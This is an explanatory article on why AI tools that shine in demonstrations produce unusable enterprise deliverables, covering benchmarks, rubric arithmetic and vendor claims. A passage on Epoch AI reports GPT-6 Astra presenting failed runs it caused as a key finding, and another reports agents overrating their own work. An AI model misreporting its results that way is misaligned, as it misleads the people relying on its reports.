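# Why language models that impress in demonstrations can produce poor work on enterprise tasks, and how buyers can test for it

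## What a demonstration, a benchmark score and an output review each measure

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text, using patterns extracted from very large collections of writing. Software companies build office tools on these models, and organisations buy the tools to draft letters, fill in spreadsheets, summarise files or change program code. Buyers usually see a demonstration by the seller and some published test scores before they decide. Both can be excellent, and the tool's work can still fail when someone who knows the job checks it. This is partly because a demonstration, a test score and a close check of finished work measure different things, so a good result on one does not imply a good result on another.

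### The tool, the task and the people

A model by itself only turns text into text. To open a contract, search a folder or save a spreadsheet, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions and limits its time or computation. With a harness, a model can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps and choosing each next step itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together.

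The choice of harness can determine whether a tool finishes the job. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) tested models on tasks drawn from real workplace sessions. In a harness named Hermes, approval checks often blocked actions that Claude models relied on, and some long runs broke off before the model had finished writing its file. The same models often completed the same tasks in two other harnesses, Claude Code and DeepAgents. A buyer who reads a model's score and then buys a tool with a different harness therefore has a score for a different product. *EnterpriseVal*, an evaluation method that Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) piloted at a global bank, also includes the prompts (the written requests and instructions given to the model) and the people who check the output in the system under test. On this view, two departments that use the same model but check its work differently have different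 systems.

An enterprise task is a piece of work that an organisation would otherwise assign to an employee or contractor. Its finished output, such as a memo, spreadsheet, drawing or code change, is the deliverable. Advising a manager whether to renew a contract calls for a deliverable, and the correct answer to "What is the notice period in this contract?" is only one part of it. Recent test designs have also moved beyond answers. *SQBench* (2026), for example, explicitly extends the unit of evaluation to a deliverable that someone can verify.

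In a hypothetical purchase, a manufacturer has several hundred supplier contracts, and somebody has to renew, renegotiate or end each one before it runs out. An analyst reads the contract, its amendments and the spending records, then writes a one-page memo for the manager who decides. A software company, the seller, offers a tool that drafts the memo. The head of procurement, who approves the purchase, is the buyer, the analyst is the user, and the manager is the recipient. The buyer watches the demonstration but seldom reads a renewal memo. The manager, who has to deal with the consequences of a bad memo, never saw the demonstration and had no part in judging the evidence for the tool.

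### Three kinds of evidence

In a demonstration, the seller chooses the tasks, the prompts and which runs, or attempts at a task, to show. A demonstration can establish that the tool succeeds on some input, which is useful to know because many tools cannot do the job at all, but it doesn't measure how often the tool succeeds. As an invented example, suppose the memo tool gets one contract in five right, and each result is independent of the others. Even an honest seller who rehearses with ten contracts then has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of finding at least one good memo to show.

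Andrej Karpathy worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for five years. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an early Waymo car had given him what seemed a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, but a usable product still took many more years. Karpathy counts progress in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He trusts a demo "someone cooked up just to show you" least, and one that the viewer can interact with somewhat more. This is one engineer's experience in one industry. By his account, the gap between demonstration and product is wide where failure has serious consequences and may hardly exist elsewhere, so it matters more for a contract deadline than for a draft birthday message.

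A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score measures a model's average performance on that set. OpenAI's GDPval, for instance, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), each task consists of a prompt and sometimes reference files. The model returns a document or spreadsheet, and experts compare it with a professional's version and pick the better one or declare a tie. Other benchmarks use a rubric, a list of requirements for the deliverable, and report a rubric score, the share of requirements met. An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's output, often does the marking.

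*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average probability of success on the tasks in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is the average over the much larger population of similar tasks from which the benchmark might have come. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because a different sample of tasks would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, and a buyer who pays extra for a lead of a few points may be paying for a difference due to the choice of tasks.

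Even generalised accuracy only extends to tasks like those in the benchmark, and an organisation's own work may be unlike them. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval gives the model just the information it needs, in a single unchanging request, without the policies and half-relevant files that surround an office job. A benchmark may also test only part of a work process. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a GDPval task in which the model must create a tool to assess the risk of applicants for federal grants. The graders judge the quality of the tool, but the test doesn't cover the grant review in which it would be used.

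Benchmarks can still be useful to a buyer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance, describes them as an aid to procurement decisions, particularly for organisations short of time or expertise, but notes that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Ali and colleagues sensibly suggest using GDPval to shortlist families of models, then a test on the firm's own tasks to decide whether to deploy.

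An output review is a close inspection of a deliverable by someone competent to accept or reject it. It measures whether the work is usable. The results of many reviews can be summarised as an acceptance rate, the share of deliverables that a competent reviewer would accept without changes. This rate can be far below the rubric score. If ten renewal memos each meet 19 of 20 listed requirements but all miss the correct notice date, their rubric score is 95% and their acceptance rate is zero. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a smaller gap at their own research organisation, where the leading models satisfied 65% of the rubric on average but every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision.

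The reviewer has to check the work itself, not the tool's account of it. In an example from Anthropic, a travel agent program ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Expert review is also slow and expensive, so organisations do little of it. Reviewing five memos shows whether those five are usable, but the share of usable memos across several hundred contracts remains very uncertain.

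### A memo that reads well

Here is a memo from the invented tool. The supplier, the contract and all the figures are made up.

> Northmere Packaging: renewal recommendation
>
> We recommend renewing. The current term ends on 31 March 2027 and renews automatically for 24 months unless we give notice by 30 January 2027. We spent €410,000 over the past year. Deliveries arrived on time in eleven of those twelve months, and no quality claims are open. If our needs change after renewal, we can end the agreement on 30 days' notice under clause 14.6, so the commitment carries little risk.

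An analyst who checks this output against the contract file finds three faults. At a glance it looks good because it is short, leads with the recommendation, and gives a date, a sum and a clause number.

| In the memo | In the contract file | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice by 30 January 2027 | The original contract asks for 60 days' notice, but a later amendment asks for 90, so the last day is 31 December 2026 | A manager who gives notice in January is too late, and the contract runs for another 24 months |
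| Nothing about future prices | Clause 7.4 lets the supplier raise prices by up to 8% on renewal | The manager does not weigh an extra cost of up to €32,800 a year |
| Clause 14.6 allows exit on 30 days' notice | Clause 14 ends at 14.4, and no other clause gives such a right | The argument that renewal carries little risk has no basis |

A reader who has only the memo cannot see any of these faults, and simple checks can miss some of them too. Ali and colleagues measure a hallucination rate, the share of sentences that make a claim the permitted sources do not support. The sentence about clause 14.6 would count towards that rate. The missing price clause would not, because there is no sentence to test, but they also measure the share of expected elements that a draft contains. A checker looking for support for the notice date will find 60 days in the original contract, a genuine document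 in the file, and may well pass the sentence.

Real systems make the same kind of mistake. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 11 professional projects, rebuilt with the help of 13 experts. In a financial due diligence project, new feedback corrected a payment from 48.415 million yuan to 42.492 million. One system recorded the right amount in its change note but left the old amount in the schedule that fed the calculations. In an audit project, another system stated in its summary that nobody had verified the completeness of the data, but still claimed a complete sample in the detailed workpaper. Someone who read only the change note or the summary would have missed these errors. Across all the systems, the final packages averaged 75.8 out of 100 for completeness and 54.4 for usability, so the systems were better at covering the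 requested content than at producing something the client could use.

### Where the gap can come from

One possible reason a tool does better in a demonstration than at work is that the evidence was selected. The seller of the memo tool picks the contracts for the demonstration, and is likely to pick ones without amendments. Developers can also skew a reported score by tuning the tool's prompts and settings on the same tasks used to produce it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in testing. Held-out tasks, which nobody tuning the tool has seen, protect against it.

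A demonstration can also hide prompt sensitivity, which is the change in a model's results when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents often cope with real technical failures, such as a service that times out, yet fail when a request is reworded. Access@k is the chance that at least one of *k* wordings of a request succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all *k* do. Access@k is enough for a demonstration, because the seller's staff know which wording works and can use it. A department with twenty analysts, each with their own way of asking, needs something close to Reliable@k.

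A buyer can count an output as a success without anyone having read it. The Northmere memo would pass as one in a pilot project that tracked memos drafted and hours saved, and in a survey of users who found the drafts clear. Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that defects are caught, because the analyst may skim the draft and pass it on. Ali and colleagues therefore propose measuring the human check like any other component, by planting known defects in the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

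A model that did well in a demonstration may also do poorly in a test because the test was badly set up. Elicitation is the effort that goes into prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that with too little of it, an evaluator can miss abilities that a model doesn't display under default settings. Brand and Burnham suspect that this happened in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. The models had one hour and little of the relevant software. Later tests allowed more time and included more programs, but the next model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, still completed only about 4% of the projects to the required standard, so the poor conditions explain at most part of the low scores. A buyer can make the same error.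 If the tester uploads the Northmere contract but forgets the amendment, any tool's memo will give the wrong notice date.

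## How benchmark scores compare with work that experts have reviewed

In October 2026 Scale Labs, a research group that ranks AI models, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The same page listed it at 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, where people compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with the version that a professional delivered. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 21.25%. The scores on the two benchmarks differ partly because the index contains a lot of animation, design and 3D modelling, while SWE-Bench Pro V2 contains only code. They also differ because a person judging whether a client would accept the work can reject it for reasons that no automatic test covers.

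### Freelance projects set beside a professional's version

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on the platform Upwork for samples of past jobs. Each project consists of a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much larger ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. The collection covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. The researchers left out jobs that need conversation with a client, teamwork or physical presence, and those that graders could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They keep 230 projects private so that developers cannot train models on them.

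Three people grade each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. They read the brief, open both versions, and judge whether the agent's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share that passes is the automation rate. This is a somewhat stricter measure than the acceptance rate, because a client might be content with something slightly worse than the professional's work, especially at a lower price. The graders also know which version came from the professional, which may count against the agent. But they spent an average of only 11.4 minutes grading each project, with a limit of 20, when the work itself typically took a person more than a day. In that time, they could see that a floor plan doesn't match the client's sketch, but they would probably miss one wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet.

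Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to get when almost everything fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. When the graders had to say which of two agents' deliverables was better, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, though they rarely contradicted each other outright. As a better safeguard, the researchers audited every deliverable that had passed, so false passes probably did little to inflate the early rates.

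In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of only 2.5%, or six projects in 240. GPT-5 reached 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%.

The researchers sorted the graders' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault. A deliverable could have more than one.

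| Fault | Share of deliverables | What graders saw |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings built from basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds where the client had asked for 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, or files in the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next |

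Many of these faults were easy to detect. Anyone can notice that a video lasts only 8 seconds, and a short program can find an empty file. An organisation that received such work would at least know it had a problem, whereas the manager who reads the Northmere memo has no reason to doubt the notice date.

The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Because report writing is among them, the index's overall rate is not a reliable forecast of how the memo tool will perform on renewal memos. The index is much more relevant to a firm that wants product renderings or animated advertisements.

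### Why GDPval gives a much higher figure

The experts who compare versions for GDPval don't know which one is the professional's, whereas the graders of the Remote Labor Index do. By February 2026, the share of GDPval comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's version or saw no difference had reached 74%. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index at about that time was roughly 4%.

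The scoring rules are too similar to explain a difference of this size. Mazeika and colleagues define the automation rate so that it equals the chance of a win or tie against the professional. But the work is quite different. They describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration, and they accept that models were near human parity on them as early as 2025. Projects in the index often end in a drawing, a video or a 3D model, and agents failed many of these because they could not check what they had made. A model can check a memo by rereading it, but to check a floor plan or a game, it has to open the right program, operate it and look at the result.

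The evidence doesn't support project length as the explanation, even though projects in the index took people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, groups the projects by how long they took the professional. Success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the projects get longer. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can produce in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. A buyer therefore can't assume that a tool will be reliable on a task just because an employee finishes it in half an hour.

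Both figures can be right, each for its own kind of work. The renewal memo resembles a GDPval task because it turns text and numbers from a few files into one page, which is a reason for some optimism about the invented tool. But a win over a professional's version doesn't show that the work is usable, since both versions may have faults. A version that narrowly loses may also be perfectly good. The comparison also depends on what the expert checks. An expert who compared the Northmere memo with an analyst's longer draft without opening the amendment might well prefer the memo, even though its notice date is wrong.

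Although the tasks are self-contained, Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI expect models that improve on benchmarks like this to become more economically useful too. A buyer who sees a newer GDPval score should also ask who graded it. OpenAI built an automated grader for the benchmark but, as the Center for AI Safety notes, does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

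Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models more directly by giving them tasks its own staff do and grading the results as it would grade a colleague's. In its first attempt, described in *how close is ai to taking my job*, AI agents failed all three tasks chosen by the researcher Anson Ho. People at Epoch had done all three as part of their jobs, and most were close to Ho's own work.

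The October 2026 round was larger, with six models attempting 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on the rubrics, but neither produced an acceptable deliverable. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a chart so crowded that it didn't make its point clear, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one for the same task.

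GPT-6 Astra failed in a more worrying way when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text each model may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That error is harder to spot than the bad-looking chart, because a reader would have to check the runs to discover that the finding was false.

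*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. But when people graded the work by hand, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%.

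The October figures show the opposite mismatch. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the capabilities index, while Fable 5.1 scored lower, at 166, the same as Gemini 4 Argon. Yet GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on Epoch's tasks. For this organisation's work, the index was a poor guide to which of the leading models to use. It may still separate strong models from weak ones, which is enough for making a shortlist.

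Hong also found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety similarly found that agents overrated their own work on freelance projects. If an organisation lets a tool approve its own drafts, the tool will probably approve too many.

Epoch's result doesn't show that AI can do none of its work. Two Claude models matched a contractor in analysing a data centre, so the verdict depends partly on whose work sets the standard. It also depends on which tasks are included. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If testers remove each task that the models learn to do, the acceptance rate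 on the remaining tasks will stay near zero however fast the models improve. The test also covers only about a dozen tasks at one organisation, so it can't give a reliable rate for research work elsewhere. It is useful to buyers mainly as a method, in which people who know what the job requires set the tasks, read the results and decide whether they would use them.

### Code changes and executive questions

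Programming allows a fairer comparison between automatic scoring and a reviewer's standard, because both are applied to the same type of work. Many coding benchmarks run tests on the changed program and count the task as solved if the tests pass. In a real project, the maintainer responsible for the code then decides whether to merge the change into it. A maintainer may refuse a working change because it is hard to read, duplicates something that already exists or touches files it should not have touched.

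FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and FrontierCode's may be harder, so the stricter standard may not account for the whole 50-point gap. Still, the comparison rules out reading the Remote Labor Index as evidence that models fall short only in visual work.

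EuroExec has 413 questions about executive work, which is closer to the manager's side of the renewal decision. Models answer about half of them correctly, and human experts more than 90%. The experts' scores show that most of the questions have answers a competent person can find, so ambiguous questions or harsh marking are unlikely to be the main reason models score low. But EuroExec only tests answers to questions, and a model that got every one right could still write a poor memo.

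The human comparison differs across these studies, which is one reason not to compare their percentages directly.

| Test | What the grader decides | Result for a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Would a client accept this, and is it as good as the professional's version? | 21.25% (October 2026) |
| GDPval | Is this better than, or as good as, the professional's version? | 74% (February 2026) |
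| Epoch AI's own tasks | How many of the requirements for an employee's work does this meet? | 65% on average, no task acceptable (October 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Would a maintainer merge this change? | 49.1% (November 2026) |
| EuroExec | Did the model solve the question? | About 50%, against more than 90% for experts |

### Why a high rubric score can mean rejected work

Suppose that a usable renewal memo has to meet ten requirements. It must give the right notice date, the right spending figure, the terms for price increases and so on. Suppose also that the tool meets each requirement 93% of the time, and that a miss on one has no bearing on the others. The average rubric score is 93%. The chance that a memo meets all ten is 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 48%. If the manager needs all ten, more than half the memos are unusable as they stand. (These numbers are invented,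 like the tool.)

As the list of essential requirements grows, a smaller share of deliverables meets all of them. The table gives that share, again assuming that misses are independent.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 70% | 48% | 23% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In practice, misses are seldom independent. If the tool overlooks an amendment, it may get the notice date, the price and the liability cap wrong in the same memo. Clustering raises the acceptance rate because the errors fall on fewer memos. Out of 100 memos with ten requirements each, a 93% rubric score means 70 misses in total. If each miss falls in a different memo, only 30 memos are free of error. If all 70 fall in seven memos, the other 93 are free of error. A buyer who knows only the rubric score therefore can't tell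 where the acceptance rate lies between 30% and 93%.

Even that range holds only if the rubric lists what the reviewer cares about. Real reviewers forgive some misses, such as a heading in the wrong place, which makes the acceptance rate higher than calculated. They also reject work for faults the rubric doesn't list. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but gave them up because a deliverable could satisfy every listed element and still fall below a professional standard. They found this particularly with design, where the important qualities are hard to write down in advance. Similarly, a memo can contain every required fact but make the one that should decide the matter hard to find.

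Rubric items also differ in difficulty, so a model that scores 65% may have missed most of the work that takes skill. Hong and colleagues suspect that their models earned their points on the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning one into an experiment that someone could run.

Published results show a similar gap between partial and full success. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, lists a score and a separate pass rate for each model. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 77.4% and a pass rate of 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra has a higher score than Claude Opus 5.5 (73.1% against 71.6%), but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher pass rate (43.4% against 42.6%). That difference in pass rate is about one task, which is too small to favor either model, but it shows that the ranking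 can change with the measure. A seller will probably quote the measure that makes its product look better.

The head of procurement can ask the analysts which requirements are essential, then count how many of the tool's memos meet all of them. The rubric score still helps identify what to repair. If most rejected memos fail only on the notice date, the seller may be able to fix the tool by making it search for amendments first.

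### Where the gap is closing

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest record of change, because the projects and the grading standard have stayed the same.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects in 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
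| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

The rate grew 8.5-fold in a year, equivalent to doubling about every four months, though most of the rise came in one step with Fable 5. Since July the rate has grown by about a third. The original 2.5% is now badly out of date as a measure of the state of AI, but the best agent still falls short on nearly four projects in five.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the conditions. The original runs had a limit of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' description of the method, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for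 revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this loop improved results, but doesn't say by how many points.

The harness also affected results in 2025. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects with a command-line harness and 0.8% with one that operated a graphical desktop, a difference of about two projects. The conditions alone probably don't explain the jump in July. In the same update, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached 8.3% and 6.3%, well below Fable 5, although Fable 5 had a larger budget. A buyer whose tool has a small budget and no second agent should expect a lower completion rate than the published one.

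Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little. Opus 5.5, at 21.25%, is ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 20.83%, by a single project. Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate, but if the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 would be about five percentage points either way. Its lead over Fable 5.1, at 17.9%, is within that margin, though the rise from 2.5% is far outside it.

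The remaining faults also seem harder to spot, at least in the Center for AI Safety's examples. One project was to redesign an engagement ring with a different centre stone. Fable 5's version looks much better than those of earlier models, but a close look reveals crude, rounded prongs that a jeweller would not accept. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not come from its 3D model. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables shown would pass as finished work. Three examples can't establish a trend, but they suggest that checking may take more skill even as the share of good work goes up.

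On Epoch's tasks, rubric scores may be rising faster than the acceptance rate. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October, and Fable 5.2 was at 82% in November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) also reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2 on the capabilities index that month. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, the Fable models gained 17 points in about a month, but neither they nor the GPT models produced a deliverable that met the employee standard.

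The arithmetic of rubrics helps explain this pattern. When a tool meets each of ten essential requirements 65% of the time, only about 1% of its deliverables meet all ten. Raising the rate by 17 points, to 82%, increases that share to about 14%, and another 17 points, to 99%, would increase it to about 90%. A long period in which every draft needs correction can therefore end quite suddenly, as it did with Epoch's basic charts. The timing will differ between tasks, and an organisation's test of a tool on one task six months ago may now be out of date.

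## Reading the seller's demonstration and benchmark claims

The seller of the memo tool has given the head of procurement two pieces of evidence. In a meeting, the tool drafted ten renewal memos and nobody found a fault in any of them. A slide then listed high benchmark scores for the model inside the tool. Both can be accurate and still imply little about several hundred supplier contracts. To find out how much they imply, the buyer can ask five questions:

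- Who chose the tasks, and from what larger set?
- How many runs did the seller make, and how many did it leave out?
- Which harness, settings and budget produced the result?
- Who graded the work, and against what standard?
- Could the model have seen the test or its answers during training?

### Routine contracts and exceptions

Suppose that 70% of the manufacturer's contracts are routine, with one document, one notice clause and no special terms. The other 30% are exceptions, such as the Northmere contract, where an amendment changed the notice period. Suppose also that a competent reviewer would accept 95% of the tool's memos on routine contracts but only 40% of those on exceptions. (All these numbers are invented.) The acceptance rate for the whole workload is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 78.5%.

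If the seller shows ten routine contracts and the results are independent, the chance that all ten memos are acceptable is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For ten contracts drawn at random from the whole workload, it is 0.785¹⁰, or about 9%. The seller may choose routine contracts without intending to mislead anyone, because short, tidy contracts are also the easiest to explain in a meeting.

A better tool might do equally well on routine contracts but produce acceptable memos for 90% of the exceptions, which would raise its overall rate to 93.5%. Because the seller left out the exceptions and showed ten routine contracts, both tools would have the same 60% chance of a perfect result, and the demonstration wouldn't help the buyer choose between them. On ten random contracts, the better tool would have a 51% chance and the weaker one 9%.

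A seller can also choose, after the tool has run, which results to show. If its staff run the tool on more contracts than they need and show only the ten best results, the tool can look perfect even if the contracts were picked at random.

| What the seller prepares | Chance of having ten acceptable memos to show |
|---|---|
| 10 random contracts, shows all | 9% |
| 10 routine contracts, shows all | 60% |
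| 12 random contracts, shows the best 10 | 51% |
| 15 random contracts, shows the best 10 | 92% |

A seller can make a model look better than it usually is by trying it on many contracts and showing only the best memo. Trying several prompts on each contract and keeping the best memo has a similar effect. The buyer therefore needs to know how many contracts the seller tried, and how many prompts on each.

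Published scores can also count the best of several attempts, though they are usually labeled as such. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison relayed OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on security tests. One was 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which involves working out what a compiled program does. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 70% of single attempts could reach that figure, because it would fail four times in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). Allowing four attempts may be reasonable for a security engineer who can quickly test which answer works, but an analyst with four different renewal memos still has to read the contract to find out which one is right.

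Sellers also choose their first reviewers, which makes early praise weaker evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, complained at the same launch that enthusiasts got an advance look and sceptics did not. He nevertheless called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026).

### What ten out of ten proves

Suppose the ten contracts were a random sample and the seller discarded nothing. If the tool's true acceptance rate is *p*, the chance of ten acceptable memos in a row is *p*¹⁰, which is 35% for a 90% rate, 11% for an 80% rate and 5% for a rate of about 74%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a result rules out only the rates that would produce it less than 5% of the time. Ten successes in ten trials therefore rule out acceptance rates below about 74%, but not higher ones.

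If all *n* trials succeed, the lowest plausible success rate *p* solves *pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

| Random trials, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To support a 95% acceptance rate, the tool must produce 59 acceptable memos out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if one fails. That is more memos than a buyer could check in any meeting.

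Even the 74% applies at best to routine contracts, because the demonstration included no exceptions. If the tool failed on every exception, the overall acceptance rate could be as low as 0.70 × 74%, or about 52%. The 74% figure also assumes independent results, but ten contracts written from one template are closer to one trial than to ten.

Above all, it assumes that somebody checked the memos. Nobody in the meeting compared them with the contract files, so the Northmere memo would have counted as one of the ten successes.

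### Advertised accuracy and independent tests

Sellers of legal research tools have made strong claims that testing only partly supported. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested two tools from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis. Each tool searches a legal database, then passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Industry marketing also promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, often without defining hallucination.

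The researchers defined a hallucinated answer as one that contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before running the tests, so they could not choose questions that made the tools look bad. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

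| Tool, tested in spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over one in six |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | One in three |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over one in six |

All three legal research tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so the sellers were right that searching a database helps, but they overstated how much. The tools were most accurate on questions built around a false premise and did worse on the kinds lawyers really ask, so trick questions don't explain the errors. Length is part of the explanation, because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

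One error closely resembles the wrong notice date in the Northmere memo. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as good law and cited in support a later case that had overturned the rule. Both cases exist, so a seller could call the citations "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real document. A buyer who hears that term should ask whether it means the sources exist or that they support the answer.

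The percentages are too old to describe what these companies sell now. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online law and technology journal, advises caution with the study because the products it covers appear to be older versions. The researchers also picked questions to probe known weaknesses, so even in 2024 the rates did not reflect an ordinary law firm's workload. The study does show that large, reputable sellers made claims that a careful test of 202 questions could not support.

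Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and promised over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" (Federal Register, 2025). According to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The agency alleged that Workado had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, though the company claimed to have used blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well. Even if the tool was 98% accurate on academic essays, a customer checking product reviews would have got results close to chance.

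Workado settled, so no court has ruled on the FTC's allegations. The FTC's final order bars the company from claiming its detectors are effective unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado, but any buyer can ask a seller for the same kind of evidence. For the memo tool, this would be a list of the contracts tested, the memos and the reviewers' verdicts. A seller that believes its figure may also agree to warrant it in its contract with the buyer.

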